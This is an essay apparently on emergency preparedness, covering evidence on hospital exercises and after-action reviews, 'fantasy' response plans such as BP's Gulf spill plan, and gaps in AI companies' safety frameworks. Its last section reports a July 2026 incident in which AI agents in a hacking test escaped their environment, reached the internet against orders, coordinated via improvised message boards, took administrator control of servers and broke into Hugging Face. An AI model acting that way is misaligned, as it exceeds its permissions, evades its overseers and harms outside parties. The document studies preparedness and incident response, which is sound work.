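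*Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of exercises involving large numbers of injured children. Six of the studies retested staff later, and improvements from the exercises often lasted for up to six months. But the studies were small, none was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated their risk of bias as high to very high.

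Dropouts are a particular problem because they can distort the results. In one of the six studies, the average quiz score was 49% before the training and 73% four months after it, but only 14 of the 42 participants took the later quiz. If the other 28 had slipped back to 49%, the overall average would have been 57%. Dropouts don't always distort the results, though. In a study of putting on protective equipment, the staff who skipped the retest had earlier scored about the same as those who took it.

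### Performance in a later exercise

A better test is to score people in a later exercise. *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013) did this with a tabletop exercise on hazardous materials for hospitals across an American state. Hospitals that had taken part in at least three exercises in the previous three years scored significantly higher than those with fewer. The number of training courses staff had recently attended made no difference, nor did the hospital's size, its teaching status or its participants' years of experience.

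This suggests, as Topgun's record does, that people learn more from practice than from classes. But Agboola and colleagues counted earlier exercises about hazardous materials, so the hospitals may just have become familiar with that kind of scenario. The hospitals also differed in how many exercises they held before the study began, so something else about them may explain the result.

One of the studies in Baxter's review followed an emergency department that held a "disaster huddle", a drill of about seven minutes, every week for 26 weeks. Observers scored staff on eight critical actions. The scores rose significantly, though some of the improvement may have come from repeating the same test. Staff didn't get significantly faster, which is a little worrying because speed matters a great deal when dozens of patients arrive at once. Still, most hospitals could spare seven minutes a week for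 such drills.

### How better-run hospitals can make exercises look effective

Hospitals that choose to hold more exercises are probably better run in other ways too, so a researcher can mistake the effects of good management for the effects of exercises. An example with invented numbers shows how large this error can be.

Suppose 100 hospitals are well run and 100 are badly run. In a test of their emergency response, every well-run hospital scores 80 out of 100 and every badly run one scores 60. Exercises have no effect on these scores, but 80 of the well-run hospitals hold exercises often and only 20 of the badly run ones do.

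| | Exercise often | Exercise rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run hospitals, scoring 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Badly run hospitals, scoring 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Average score | 76 | 64 |

*All numbers are invented.*

The hospitals that hold frequent exercises score 12 points higher on average, even though the exercises had no effect. The difference would disappear if the researcher compared well-run hospitals only with each other, but nobody has a list of well-run hospitals.

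Agboola and colleagues found that neither hospital size nor teaching status was related to performance, so neither explains the result. They couldn't rule out that some hospitals had a capable emergency manager who both arranged many exercises and kept the phone lists up to date. Hospitals whose staff attended more training courses did no better, which is some evidence against this explanation, because such a manager would probably also send staff on more courses.

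Comparing each hospital with its own earlier record removes the effect of differences between hospitals that stay the same over time. But if a hospital runs more exercises because a new director is improving everything else too, the comparison can't separate the effect of the exercises from that of the other improvements.

Choosing at random which 100 hospitals exercise often would remove the error, because each group would then contain about 50 well-run and 50 badly run hospitals. Both groups would average about 70 if exercises did nothing, and any consistent difference beyond chance would be due to the exercises. Every hospital could still take part if half exercised this year and the other half next year, with a test for everyone in between. The people scoring the test shouldn't know which hospitals had already exercised.

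Tests should also be unannounced. *Assessing and improving hospital mass-casualty preparedness* notes that ordinary exercises tend to be highly choreographed and scheduled in advance, so they reveal little about what a hospital could do without warning. The US health department funded tools that let any hospital run a no-notice exercise covering the first 75 minutes of its response.

By a common rule of thumb, such a trial would need 64 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point improvement. The calculation is 16 × 10² ÷ 5², where 10 is the standard deviation of the scores in the example (a measure of how widely they spread around the average). Most of the published studies looked at a single hospital or a single exercise. An AI company could do something similar more cheaply by drawing lots among its on-call engineers and timing how long each one takes to stop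 a training run.

### Real emergencies and real changes

Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022), in *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, call the benefit of exercises in real incidents "almost impossible to quantify", because nobody can predict when or where such incidents will happen. But they note that participants in debriefs after real incidents often credit a recent simulation for how well people worked together.

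The evidence that exercises find faults is much stronger. Ledbury and colleagues narrowed 6,883 titles to 22 articles about exercises held where staff would have to respond in a real emergency. The most common lessons concerned equipment, staffing and communication. Some were very practical. For example, if staff only pretend to fetch the key to a cupboard during an exercise, they may discover in a real emergency that nobody knows where it is.

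Thirteen of the 22 articles (59%) reported that the organisers had acted on the lessons or would do so. That figure combines finished work with promises, and some articles didn't say what the actions were. Britain's record after Exercise Cygnus is a reason not to count the promises. But some organisers in the other nine articles may have fixed things without writing about it. Ledbury and colleagues also know of many annual exercises that never reach a journal, so 59% can't be treated as the rate for exercises in general. Ledbury and colleagues think organisers put so much work into staging an exercise that they come to see it as the end point.

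Exercises also tend to find the same faults repeatedly. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues, 2010) lists unclear leadership, poor communication with the public, too little laboratory capacity and inadequate planning for a surge of patients. The officials who ran Cygnus or Crimson Contagion would have recognized all four. ASPR TRACIE, an American government information service for health emergencies, describes a 2012 review of reports on real incidents that also found problems common to many of them. An agency that hasn't fixed these problems would probably gain more from fixing one than from holding another exercise.

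### After-action reviews

Researchers have better evidence on the review that follows an exercise than on the exercise itself. In a 2013 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples totalling 2,136 people or teams. They included a review only if its purpose was to improve rather than to judge, and if participants worked out the lessons for themselves, discussed a specific event and drew on more than one source of information.

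People and teams that held reviews performed on average 0.67 standard deviations better than the comparison groups, so an average performer with reviews would do better than about 75% of those without them.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, but their percentages match the rise in a performer's percentile rank, here from the 50th to the 75th, not the improvement in the performance itself. In an invented example where teams without reviews average 60 points, with a standard deviation of 10, reviews would raise the average to 66.7, an 11% better score.

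The average effect falls to 0.54 without three studies that found implausibly large effects, so the typical performer with reviews would beat about 71% of those without. How researchers measured performance mattered more. The effect was 0.58 in studies that used objective measures and 1.07 in those that relied on somebody's ratings. If ratings inflate the benefits of exercises to the same extent, much of the research on confidence and perceived readiness considerably overstates those benefits.

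Many of the studies didn't assign people to reviews at random. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli take some comfort in finding about the same effect in studies with a separate control group as in those that compared people with their own earlier performance. But a control group that wasn't chosen at random can have the same fault as the hospitals in the example, so this is only partly reassuring. Only six of the 46 samples came from real work instead of simulations, though the effect in those was still 0.56.

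Keiser and Arthur's 2021 meta-analysis is larger, covering 61 studies, but Australian Catholic University rates its quality lower than that of the 2013 analysis. Keiser and Arthur didn't analyse how much the results differed between studies, and their checks for whether journals favoured positive findings had mixed results. The university gives the 2013 analysis a modest rating because its studies varied in quality and their results differed a lot.

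Even with these faults, the case for reviews is fairly good. The average review took only about 18 minutes, and longer ones didn't work noticeably better. Watching a video of the performance also made little difference.

### From five people to a whole organisation

The teams in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis averaged about five members. They discussed a task just after doing it and usually got another chance soon afterwards, with about three reviews per study. If they decided to share information earlier next time, they could simply do it.

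After a national exercise, officials write a report with recommendations for other departments, which have their own budgets and priorities. The people who took part may have changed jobs before the next exercise. Discussion among the participants in Cygnus could not have expanded social care without government money. An 18-minute conversation among five people and a government report are both called after-action reviews, but the effect of the conversation is poor evidence about the effect of the report. The meta-analysis found no link between a team's size and how much it benefited, but only 11 samples reported team size, and none of this is evidence about organisations with thousands of staff.

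An AI company's on-call team could therefore expect a useful gain from practising an incident, talking it over and trying again. There is much less reason to expect a company-wide report on the same exercise to change how other departments behave.

### What effective exercises have in common

Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, searched for practices that make exercises work better. They found 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise, and much of the advice came from the organisers' own reflections. Only six studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Skryabina's 2017 review had also included eight of the 15, so when the two reviews agree, it is partly because they draw on the same studies. Five features recur in this research and in the cases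 from earlier sections, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Exercises seem to work better with a clear purpose. Chambers and colleagues recommend choosing one main aim early on, because it determines who should take part and how to score them. For example, a facilitator should help people who get stuck if the aim is to train them, but not if the aim is to find out what they can do alone. Most of the exercises in their review had several aims. Research on after-action reviews modestly supports this advice. When a team's review focused on teamwork, its effect was 1.20 on the team's performance and 0.41 on individual members' performance. But the larger figure falls to 0.55 without two of the extreme studies.

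Support for realism is broader but is based largely on participants' impressions. Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 31 studies in *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning* and linked learning to realistic scenarios, equipment and timescales. They also found that people needed enough time to correct mistakes during the exercise. Health staff in *What components of emergency preparedness exercises improve healthcare practitioners’ emergency response learning?* also credited realism, along with proper preparation and frequent exercises.

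Realism doesn't have to be expensive, however. Ratwatte and colleagues compared live exercises with simpler whiteboard exercises such as Emergo, and found that people learned similar things from both. Realistic decisions and time pressure probably matter more than smoke and fake wounds. Only six of the 36 studies they reviewed covered the simpler kind, and they didn't assess the studies' quality. Still, the finding raises doubts about a British rule, in force since 2016, under which Emergo no longer counts as the live exercise that hospitals are expected to take part in every three years.

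Organisers need to measure performance to tell whether it has improved. They can do this over long periods. In *Maintaining Preparedness to Severe Though Infrequent Threats*, evaluators scored 23 Israeli hospitals at least five times in a decade on their procedures, equipment, knowledge and training. But none of these reviews shows that measuring performance makes people perform better.

The case for giving each fix a named owner comes mainly from examples such as Exercise Alice, after which the Department of Health never assigned the 12 actions to anyone. Chambers and colleagues recommend that the people who can make the changes take part in the discussions after an exercise. These reviews include no comparison of exercises that assigned owners with exercises that didn't. I would be surprised if assigning owners made no difference, and it takes almost no effort.

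Repeated practice has the best support. Hospitals that had exercised more scored higher in Agboola's study, staff scores rose over the weekly huddles, and most of the benefits reported for after-action reviews come from studies in which people tried the task again. None of this evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigned hospitals, and the right interval between exercises is still unclear. The longest follow-up in Baxter's review was six months, so the review doesn't show whether skills last the full year between annual exercises.

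## When does a written plan fail to prepare anyone, and do AI frameworks fit that pattern?

An organisation that rehearses its plan may at least find out that the plan is bad. Some organisations write, but never test, plans for events that nobody knows how to control. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied such plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999) and called them "fantasy documents". They reassure readers, but nobody could carry them out.

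### Why organisations write fantasy documents

Clarke's main examples were American plans for cleaning up huge oil spills at sea, evacuating part of Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear power station, and recovering from a nuclear war. The planners had very little experience to draw on. Nobody had ever got a country running again after a nuclear war, for example, whereas a fire brigade has attended thousands of fires and so knows roughly how long a crew will take and what tends to go wrong.

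Organisations write these plans anyway because others expect them to. A company that admitted it couldn't clean up a large spill would give regulators a reason to keep its tankers in port, and regulators who want the oil to flow have little reason to question its plan. On Clarke's account, the plan makes the open question of whether anyone can clean up such a spill at all look like a technical matter for experts.

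Such plans are persuasive partly because they compare the unfamiliar event with a familiar one. Oil spill planners reasoned about huge spills in the open sea from small spills in calm water. Floating barriers and skimmers (vessels that lift oil off the surface) work fairly well on those small spills but mostly don't work on huge ones at sea. Civil defence planners treated nuclear war as a very large natural disaster.

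An organization can estimate a risk precisely and still be unprepared for it. In 1987 Alyeska, the consortium that ran the oil terminal at Valdez in Alaska, estimated that a spill of more than 200,000 barrels would happen once in 241 years. If that was right, the chance of one in the first 12 years of shipping was about 5%. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled more than 200,000 barrels in the twelfth year. One spill can't prove the estimate wrong, but Alyeska wasn't ready to respond. Its response barge was out of service for repairs and took more than 12 hours to reach the ship, when it should have taken about five.

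The people who write a fantasy document may sincerely believe in it. Clarke saw a danger in this, since people who think they have solved a problem stop working on it. These plans don't always persuade others, though. Suffolk County, where the Shoreham power station stood, decided that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in the planning. The station never opened commercially.

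### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil began to pour from BP's well about 1,500 metres below the surface. The federal regulator had approved BP's 582-page spill response plan for the region.

Journalists and members of Congress soon found mistakes in it. The plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the local wildlife, though none of them live in the Gulf. A wildlife expert it named had died in 2005, four years before the plan was dated. A web address for an equipment supplier led to a Japanese shopping site.

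These mistakes showed that nobody had read the plan carefully, but correcting them would not have stopped the oil. The more serious fault was in the quantities. BP had planned for a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the actual flow, and stated that it could call on enough equipment to recover about 490,000. By the federal government's later estimates, the well released 4.9 million barrels in 87 days, and skimmers recovered about 3% of that:

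(0.03 × 4.9 million) ÷ 87 ≈ 1,700 barrels a day

That is less than half a percent of the stated capacity. Crews burned another 5% of the oil and captured 17% directly from the well, mostly with equipment that engineers built or adapted during the emergency.

The figure on paper was so high because federal rules rated a skimmer at a fifth of the liquid it could process in a day, regardless of how much oil it would reach. But oil on the open sea spreads into a thin film. Suppose a skimmer clears a strip 20 metres wide at half a metre a second, and the oil is a tenth of a millimetre thick. Working day and night, it would collect about 540 barrels a day, however powerful its pumps. BP would have needed about 900 such skimmers to recover what it had promised.

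BP also had no tested way to stop a blowout at that depth quickly. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, made this point and criticised the regulator's review of the plan. Four of BP's competitors had nearly identical plans from the same contractor, and three of those also mentioned walruses. An oil company that hires a contractor to write its plan, and gets nearly the same plan as its competitors, has probably learned very little from it.

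### Planning without a good plan

Perry and Lindell (2003), in *Preparedness for Emergency Response*, distinguish the written plan from the continuing process of planning. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American governments were producing many plans for terrorism, and Perry and Lindell worried that the focus on documents would distract people from becoming prepared. They see a plan as only a record of how far the planning had got when it was written.

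For Perry and Lindell, planning includes learning how a hazard behaves and how people really react to it, agreeing with other organisations who will do what, training staff, and testing the arrangements in exercises. They advise planners to care more about an appropriate response than a fast one, and to expect resistance, because planning costs money and can threaten somebody's authority. Eisenhower valued planning for what people learn from it, and Perry and Lindell would add what the organisation gains, such as trained staff and working agreements.

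An unrealistic plan can still leave some of this behind. To write it, somebody may have to phone other organisations, find money in a budget and make a particular person responsible. BP had a contract with the Marine Spill Response Corporation, which the oil industry had set up after the *Exxon Valdez* disaster. BP could call on the corporation's ships and trained crews from the first day, though they weren't nearly enough. Britain's preparations for leaving the European Union left it with staff and medicines that it later used in the pandemic.

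This is good evidence that a bad plan can still be useful. But the contracts, which US law had required since 1990, helped more than the rest of the 582-page plan. To judge whether a plan has prepared anybody, readers should look for the people, money and agreements behind it.

### Five questions for the AI frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a policy, so it doesn't need to include operational details such as phone numbers. But if companies want credit for being ready, it is fair to ask how much of a response their frameworks provide for.

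| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a training run or withdraw a model? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development and release | Leadership decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Company councils approve release |
| Does it cover models used only inside the company? | Some | Yes at the Critical level, and some agents below it | Large-scale use, for thresholds on AI research |
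| Does it provide for emergency exercises? | No | No, though the 2023 version did | No |
| Does it name outsiders to contact in an emergency? | No | No | Only "appropriate government authorities" |
| Does it assign money and people? | One officer oversees resources, with no amounts | No amounts | No amounts |

All three companies are much clearer about planned decisions than about sudden ones. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do about future models. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and then advises the leadership. Either procedure could work well for a launch three weeks away. But an engineer who sees a model misbehaving at three in the morning would need to know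 whether she can stop it herself, and Anthropic's policy doesn't cover that.

The frameworks cover internal models better than they used to. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a review before internal deployment and a long appendix on monitoring how staff use the models. OpenAI's rule for Critical models, which held up work on Astra, also applies before release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to the large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

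Exercises are the clearest gap. Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the Safety Advisory Group was to call for "safety drills", recommended at least once a year, so the company could practise its default response to a fast-moving emergency. The April 2025 version doesn't mention these drills. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version, which would be an obvious place to restore them. Anthropic's policy provides for attacks on its own safeguards, but those test the classifiers more than the people who would have to respond.

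The frameworks are also vague about whom to tell. Anthropic must share its decisions on Risk Reports with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it promises to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying weapons threats. These steps are useful before an emergency, but during one the company might need to reach the operator of a particular data centre within minutes. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical abilities and told the public the next day. A company can therefore disclose quickly without a named contact, but a public announcement can't replace a call to the person who can disconnect a server.

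Anthropic's policy has become less specific about money. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the first version included a promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause in training. None of the other frameworks they examined had anything similar, and Anthropic later removed the promise. Such a promise is valuable preparation even if a company never makes an unbreakable commitment to stop. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in November 2026, it needed to be able to afford the pause whether or not a rule required it.

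### Plans that outsiders can't see

A company may have plans that its framework leaves out. Anthropic says it will address legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents, and OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose. Companies may therefore have drawn up contact lists to comply with incident-reporting laws, even if their voluntary frameworks don't mention those lists.

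Companies also have good reasons to keep some plans secret, since knowing who can shut down which systems would help an attacker. In October 2024 Anthropic described some of its plans in a non-binding note. It was developing procedures for patching newly discovered jailbreaks, with a way to adjust the model's instructions if a patch wasn't ready and a route for passing difficult cases to human reviewers. It also planned to write playbooks for investigating security alerts and to set up decoys, including fake model weights, to reveal intruders. These plans don't show what staff could do today, but they suggest that Anthropic keeps its incident procedures outside the policy. OpenAI has since published parts of its own procedures, including the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm.

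Outsiders can't check a secret plan, though, and even BP's public plan was available for months before anyone objected to its mention of walruses. A company could let an independent reviewer watch an exercise and publish only whether staff met their targets. Anthropic's annual outside review of its procedures can't do this, because the company's policy doesn't require exercises.

### Are the frameworks fantasy documents?

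Some parts of the frameworks clearly aren't fantasies. Anthropic built the classifiers that its old policy called for, and OpenAI held up work on Astra until it had protections in place. The part that most resembled a fantasy was Anthropic's old expectation that it would soon defend its model weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic has since turned this into a recommendation for the whole industry, which weakened a promise but made the document more accurate about what the company can do alone.

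AI companies mostly promise no emergency response in their frameworks. Readers of BP's plan were wrong to believe its figure for skimmers, whereas a reader of an AI framework could wrongly assume that so much detail about thresholds must come with an emergency plan.

Collman and colleagues, writing as individual researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the frameworks give false reassurance about prevention too. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a sensible walker avoids the mines she can detect, improves her detector, and allows for mines it will miss. They find that most frameworks attempt the first task, a few make some progress on the second, and almost none deal with the third. For example, Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of its framework that very persuasive models could be dangerous, but left this risk out of its commitments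 because it didn't understand the problem well enough.

They also object to treating a test result as a fact about the model. If a model fails to do something dangerous in a test, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have hidden what it can do. A company should therefore write that it *believes* a model is below a threshold, and estimate how often such beliefs are wrong. Google DeepMind planned to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of deception, and they ask what its staff would do after a warning and how quickly, which is also a good question about response capacity.

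The critique covers framework versions from December 2023 to March 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced theirs. Anthropic's Risk Reports address part of the complaint, but its policy still doesn't require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which Collman and colleagues want every company to publish and keep updating.

Clarke's work gives a reason to be careful with that request. Alyeska did publish a probability, "once in 241 years", and it made the company's plan look more scientific than it was. A probability can show readers where they disagree with a company, but only if the company also explains how little evidence supports the number. Collman and colleagues would probably agree, since they want wide uncertainty wherever understanding is poor. They also cite the oil industry as an example of good practice, because it formally records which risks it knew about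 and uses accidents to find those it had missed. But BP worked in that industry, so good procedures for recording risks don't guarantee that anyone will take a response plan seriously.

### Mengesha's registry of response plans

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the frameworks rest on the assumption that prevention will succeed. He still thinks prevention is the best investment against the worst risks, but says that even 99% reliability won't contain everything. For example, if a company faces 50 separate dangerous situations and its safeguards work 99% of the time in each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

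Several kinds of failure fall between the categories in the frameworks. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself. This isn't yet a catastrophe, but somebody has to decide how much effort to put into tracking the model down. Another is a cyberattack that disables the safety systems in a biology laboratory. The company, its cloud provider, the laboratory and the government would all have to act, and they might never have discussed such an attack with each other before.

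He thinks companies neglect this work because they would pay for it while everyone else shared the benefit. Keeping their intentions vague also gives them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

His solution is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file their planned response to a given scenario, what would trigger it, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the answers to look for gaps, then update the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

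Suppose a model has escaped and is renting computers from a cloud provider. The AI company's filed plan is to ask the provider to close the model's accounts. The provider's filed plan is to wait for a court order before closing any customer's account. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they leave the model running. Someone comparing the plans in a registry could find this conflict in an afternoon, and fixing it in advance would be much easier than arguing about it during the emergency.

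The registry could also fill with fantasy documents. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file detailed plans they can't or don't intend to carry out, that everyone might feel safer just because the plans exist, and that companies or officials might control which scenarios are included. He proposes rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or government contracts. Those rewards give a company a reason to hire a contractor who writes impressive plans, as the oil companies did. The oil companies' regulator had all the nearly identical plans and could have compared them, but it approved them.

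His stronger safeguard is a bond that a company would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. This would discourage empty promises but also encourage companies to choose triggers that are hard to meet. Exercises would help more. Mengesha includes regular tabletop exercises even in the smallest version of the registry, and if the cloud provider's duty manager had to take part in one, she would soon say what she could and couldn't do. The registry's value depends heavily on those exercises, so it would make sense to run a few first and write the forms later.

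### Deciding when an AI emergency has begun

The research organisation RAND reached similar conclusions about incidents in which people can no longer adequately control an AI system. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' frameworks differed on how to escalate a problem, and governments had no shared way to analyse one. The report recommends that AI developers set out escalation procedures, test them in regular exercises, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

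They think ordinary security tools might not be enough, and that containment could fail if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response plan can help with the first kind. For the second, he recommends investing immediately in making society harder for an AI system to attack. A company's plan for regaining control in that case would be a fantasy document in Clarke's sense.

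China has gone further than most countries in writing such procedures down. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, nine months after the first draft. The guide's existence doesn't show whether it is practical or just another plan that will go unused.

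### AI crisis exercises so far

Governments and companies have held a few exercises. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a four-hour tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 experts from government and industry, and it held a second exercise that September. In January 2025 the agency used what it had learned to publish a playbook on how companies and government can voluntarily share information about such incidents. Participants rehearsed cooperation between organisations, which Mengesha finds missing, but the exercises concerned cybersecurity more than a model that its developer can't control.

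RAND has rehearsed that harder case in four runs of an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played members of the US National Security Council advising the president. They wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting alone, and some of those responses were incompatible. Many thought current capabilities wouldn't be sufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread so widely. Participants also wanted a detailed response plan ready before the crisis.

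RAND's exercise began when the attack was already global, so it has the same limitation as Cygnus and Crimson Contagion. It showed what the government would lack late in a crisis, but gave nobody practice at the early stage, when an AI company might still be able to switch something off. Because the exercise was RAND's, it also doesn't show that the government has practised.

In July 2026, members of Congress took part in a tabletop exercise on a Taiwan crisis that included AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Politicians would have to make decisions in such a crisis, so it helps them to think about it early. But the exercise would teach an AI company little about its own systems, because AI was used in it as a weapon in a familiar kind of conflict.

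Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) quotes an Axios report that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what might happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The scenarios concern how the public and politicians would turn on the industry. Planning for that reaction is legitimate and may even make executives take prevention more seriously, but it does not help restore water. Executives should rehearse the shutdown at least as often as the hearings in Congress.

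### Which lessons carry over to AI

The hazard is new, so AI companies can't prepare for it as precisely as Topgun's pilots prepared for MiGs. Mengesha points out that other fields have a shared vocabulary. Nuclear agencies use an international scale for accidents, and health agencies have agreed rules on how quickly a country must report an outbreak. AI incidents are harder to classify because one may begin as a security problem and end as a medical one. But some preparation helps in almost any emergency, just as contact tracing would help against many diseases. Whatever a model has done, staff may need to stop it, withdraw its passwords, preserve the records and reach the cloud provider.

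Responders may also have very little time. In some AI incidents the damage could be done before a committee could join a call, and exercises won't make people fast enough to prevent it. The hospital staff who practised every week got better at choosing the right actions but not significantly faster. Companies therefore need automatic stops for the quickest incidents, which are more like a safeguard than training. Rehearsal helps more with incidents that last hours or days, and with deciding when it is safe to switch things back on. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* makes the general point that the tools and plans for an AI crisis have to exist long before the crisis.

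Real AI catastrophes will, with luck, be too rare to learn from. The best evidence that practice works comes from small teams that repeat a task and discuss it. That evidence applies well to an on-call team practising how to stop a training run, but much less well to a government's response to rogue AI agents, which nobody has seen. Repeating a single imagined scenario of that kind could be harmful if people learn its details too well, as the residents of Unosumai learned the way to the wrong building. Organisers can reduce this danger by changing the scenario each time and keeping the basic tasks the same.

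Cooperation between rivals may be the hardest part. Louisiana's parishes disagreed about who should evacuate first, but the governor could make them settle it. AI companies compete for customers and staff, keep technical secrets from one another, and operate in countries that distrust each other. Mengesha thinks a worldwide agreement is unrealistic and suggests starting with a single country or a few willing companies, using procedures that others could join later.

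The oil industry did something like this after the BP disaster. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell agreed to spend $1 billion on shared equipment to cap and contain a deep-water blowout, which none of them had been ready to do alone. They were still competitors, but the government had halted deep-water drilling and soon required companies to show they could contain a blowout before drilling again.

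## How prepared was OpenAI for the Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had published its first safety framework two and a half years earlier and had a written plan for AI safety incidents. Even so, its staff did not contain the problem until about eight weeks after they first saw warning signs.

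Almost all public information about the response comes from OpenAI. On 26 August it published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both are fairly frank, though they differ slightly on the most awkward point. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says that they "should have".

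### Three warnings before the break-in

A team at OpenAI noticed the first signs in late May, when it saw an agent (a model carrying out a task by itself) exchanging messages with other agents through a shared server. The team also saw agents accessing the internet, although OpenAI had forbidden it.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

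A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, staff discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it, and they opened a security incident. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they had found and built a replacement. OpenAI let the tests resume on 7 July, and just after midnight agents were on the internet again.

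The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a new alert in OpenAI's network led to a fuller investigation. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI began containing the problem that day and announced its role on 21 July.

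| Date | Sign of trouble | Days before the break-in began | Days until containment on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | About 46 | About 55 |
| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert and let the test continue | 14 | 23 |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident, and tests resume two days later | 6 | 15 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | Already over | 4 |
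| 19 July | A new alert leads to a full investigation | Already over | 1 |

*The late-May figures count from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through the server.*

All but one of the 55 days had passed before the alert of 19 July, so a faster response to that alert could have saved at most a day. Hugging Face had already locked the agents out by then, so OpenAI's containment came too late to help Hugging Face. Containment still helped OpenAI, because agents had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters on 19 July.

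The responders on 5 July contained what they took to be the problem, a compromised server. But they hadn't worked out why agents that were meant to work alone were cooperating, and the same behaviour returned when the tests resumed. A pause only delays this kind of trouble unless somebody also decides what staff must understand before they restart.

People understandably dismissed the early signs. In a hacking test, staff tell the agents to attack software, so signs of an attack can look like the test working. People would probably have taken the same alert more seriously if it had come from the payroll department.

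The failure to share information is harder to excuse. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the agents communicating, yet the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know how significant this was, or even that the message board existed. British officials had made the same mistake when nobody combined the findings of Exercises Alice and Cygnus, although they had years to do so and OpenAI had only weeks.

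### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI also let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that several OpenAI researchers told them the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. It isn't clear whether the researchers knew this at the time or learned it later, while investigating the incident. If they knew at the time, the information was more widespread than OpenAI's account of a single team suggests.

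The investigators also read the transcript of the agent that apparently first gained administrator control of the server, on 26 June. The agent comes across other agents' messages and writes that they are helping one another. Anyone who had read that transcript when the alert went off the next day would have mostly understood what was happening.

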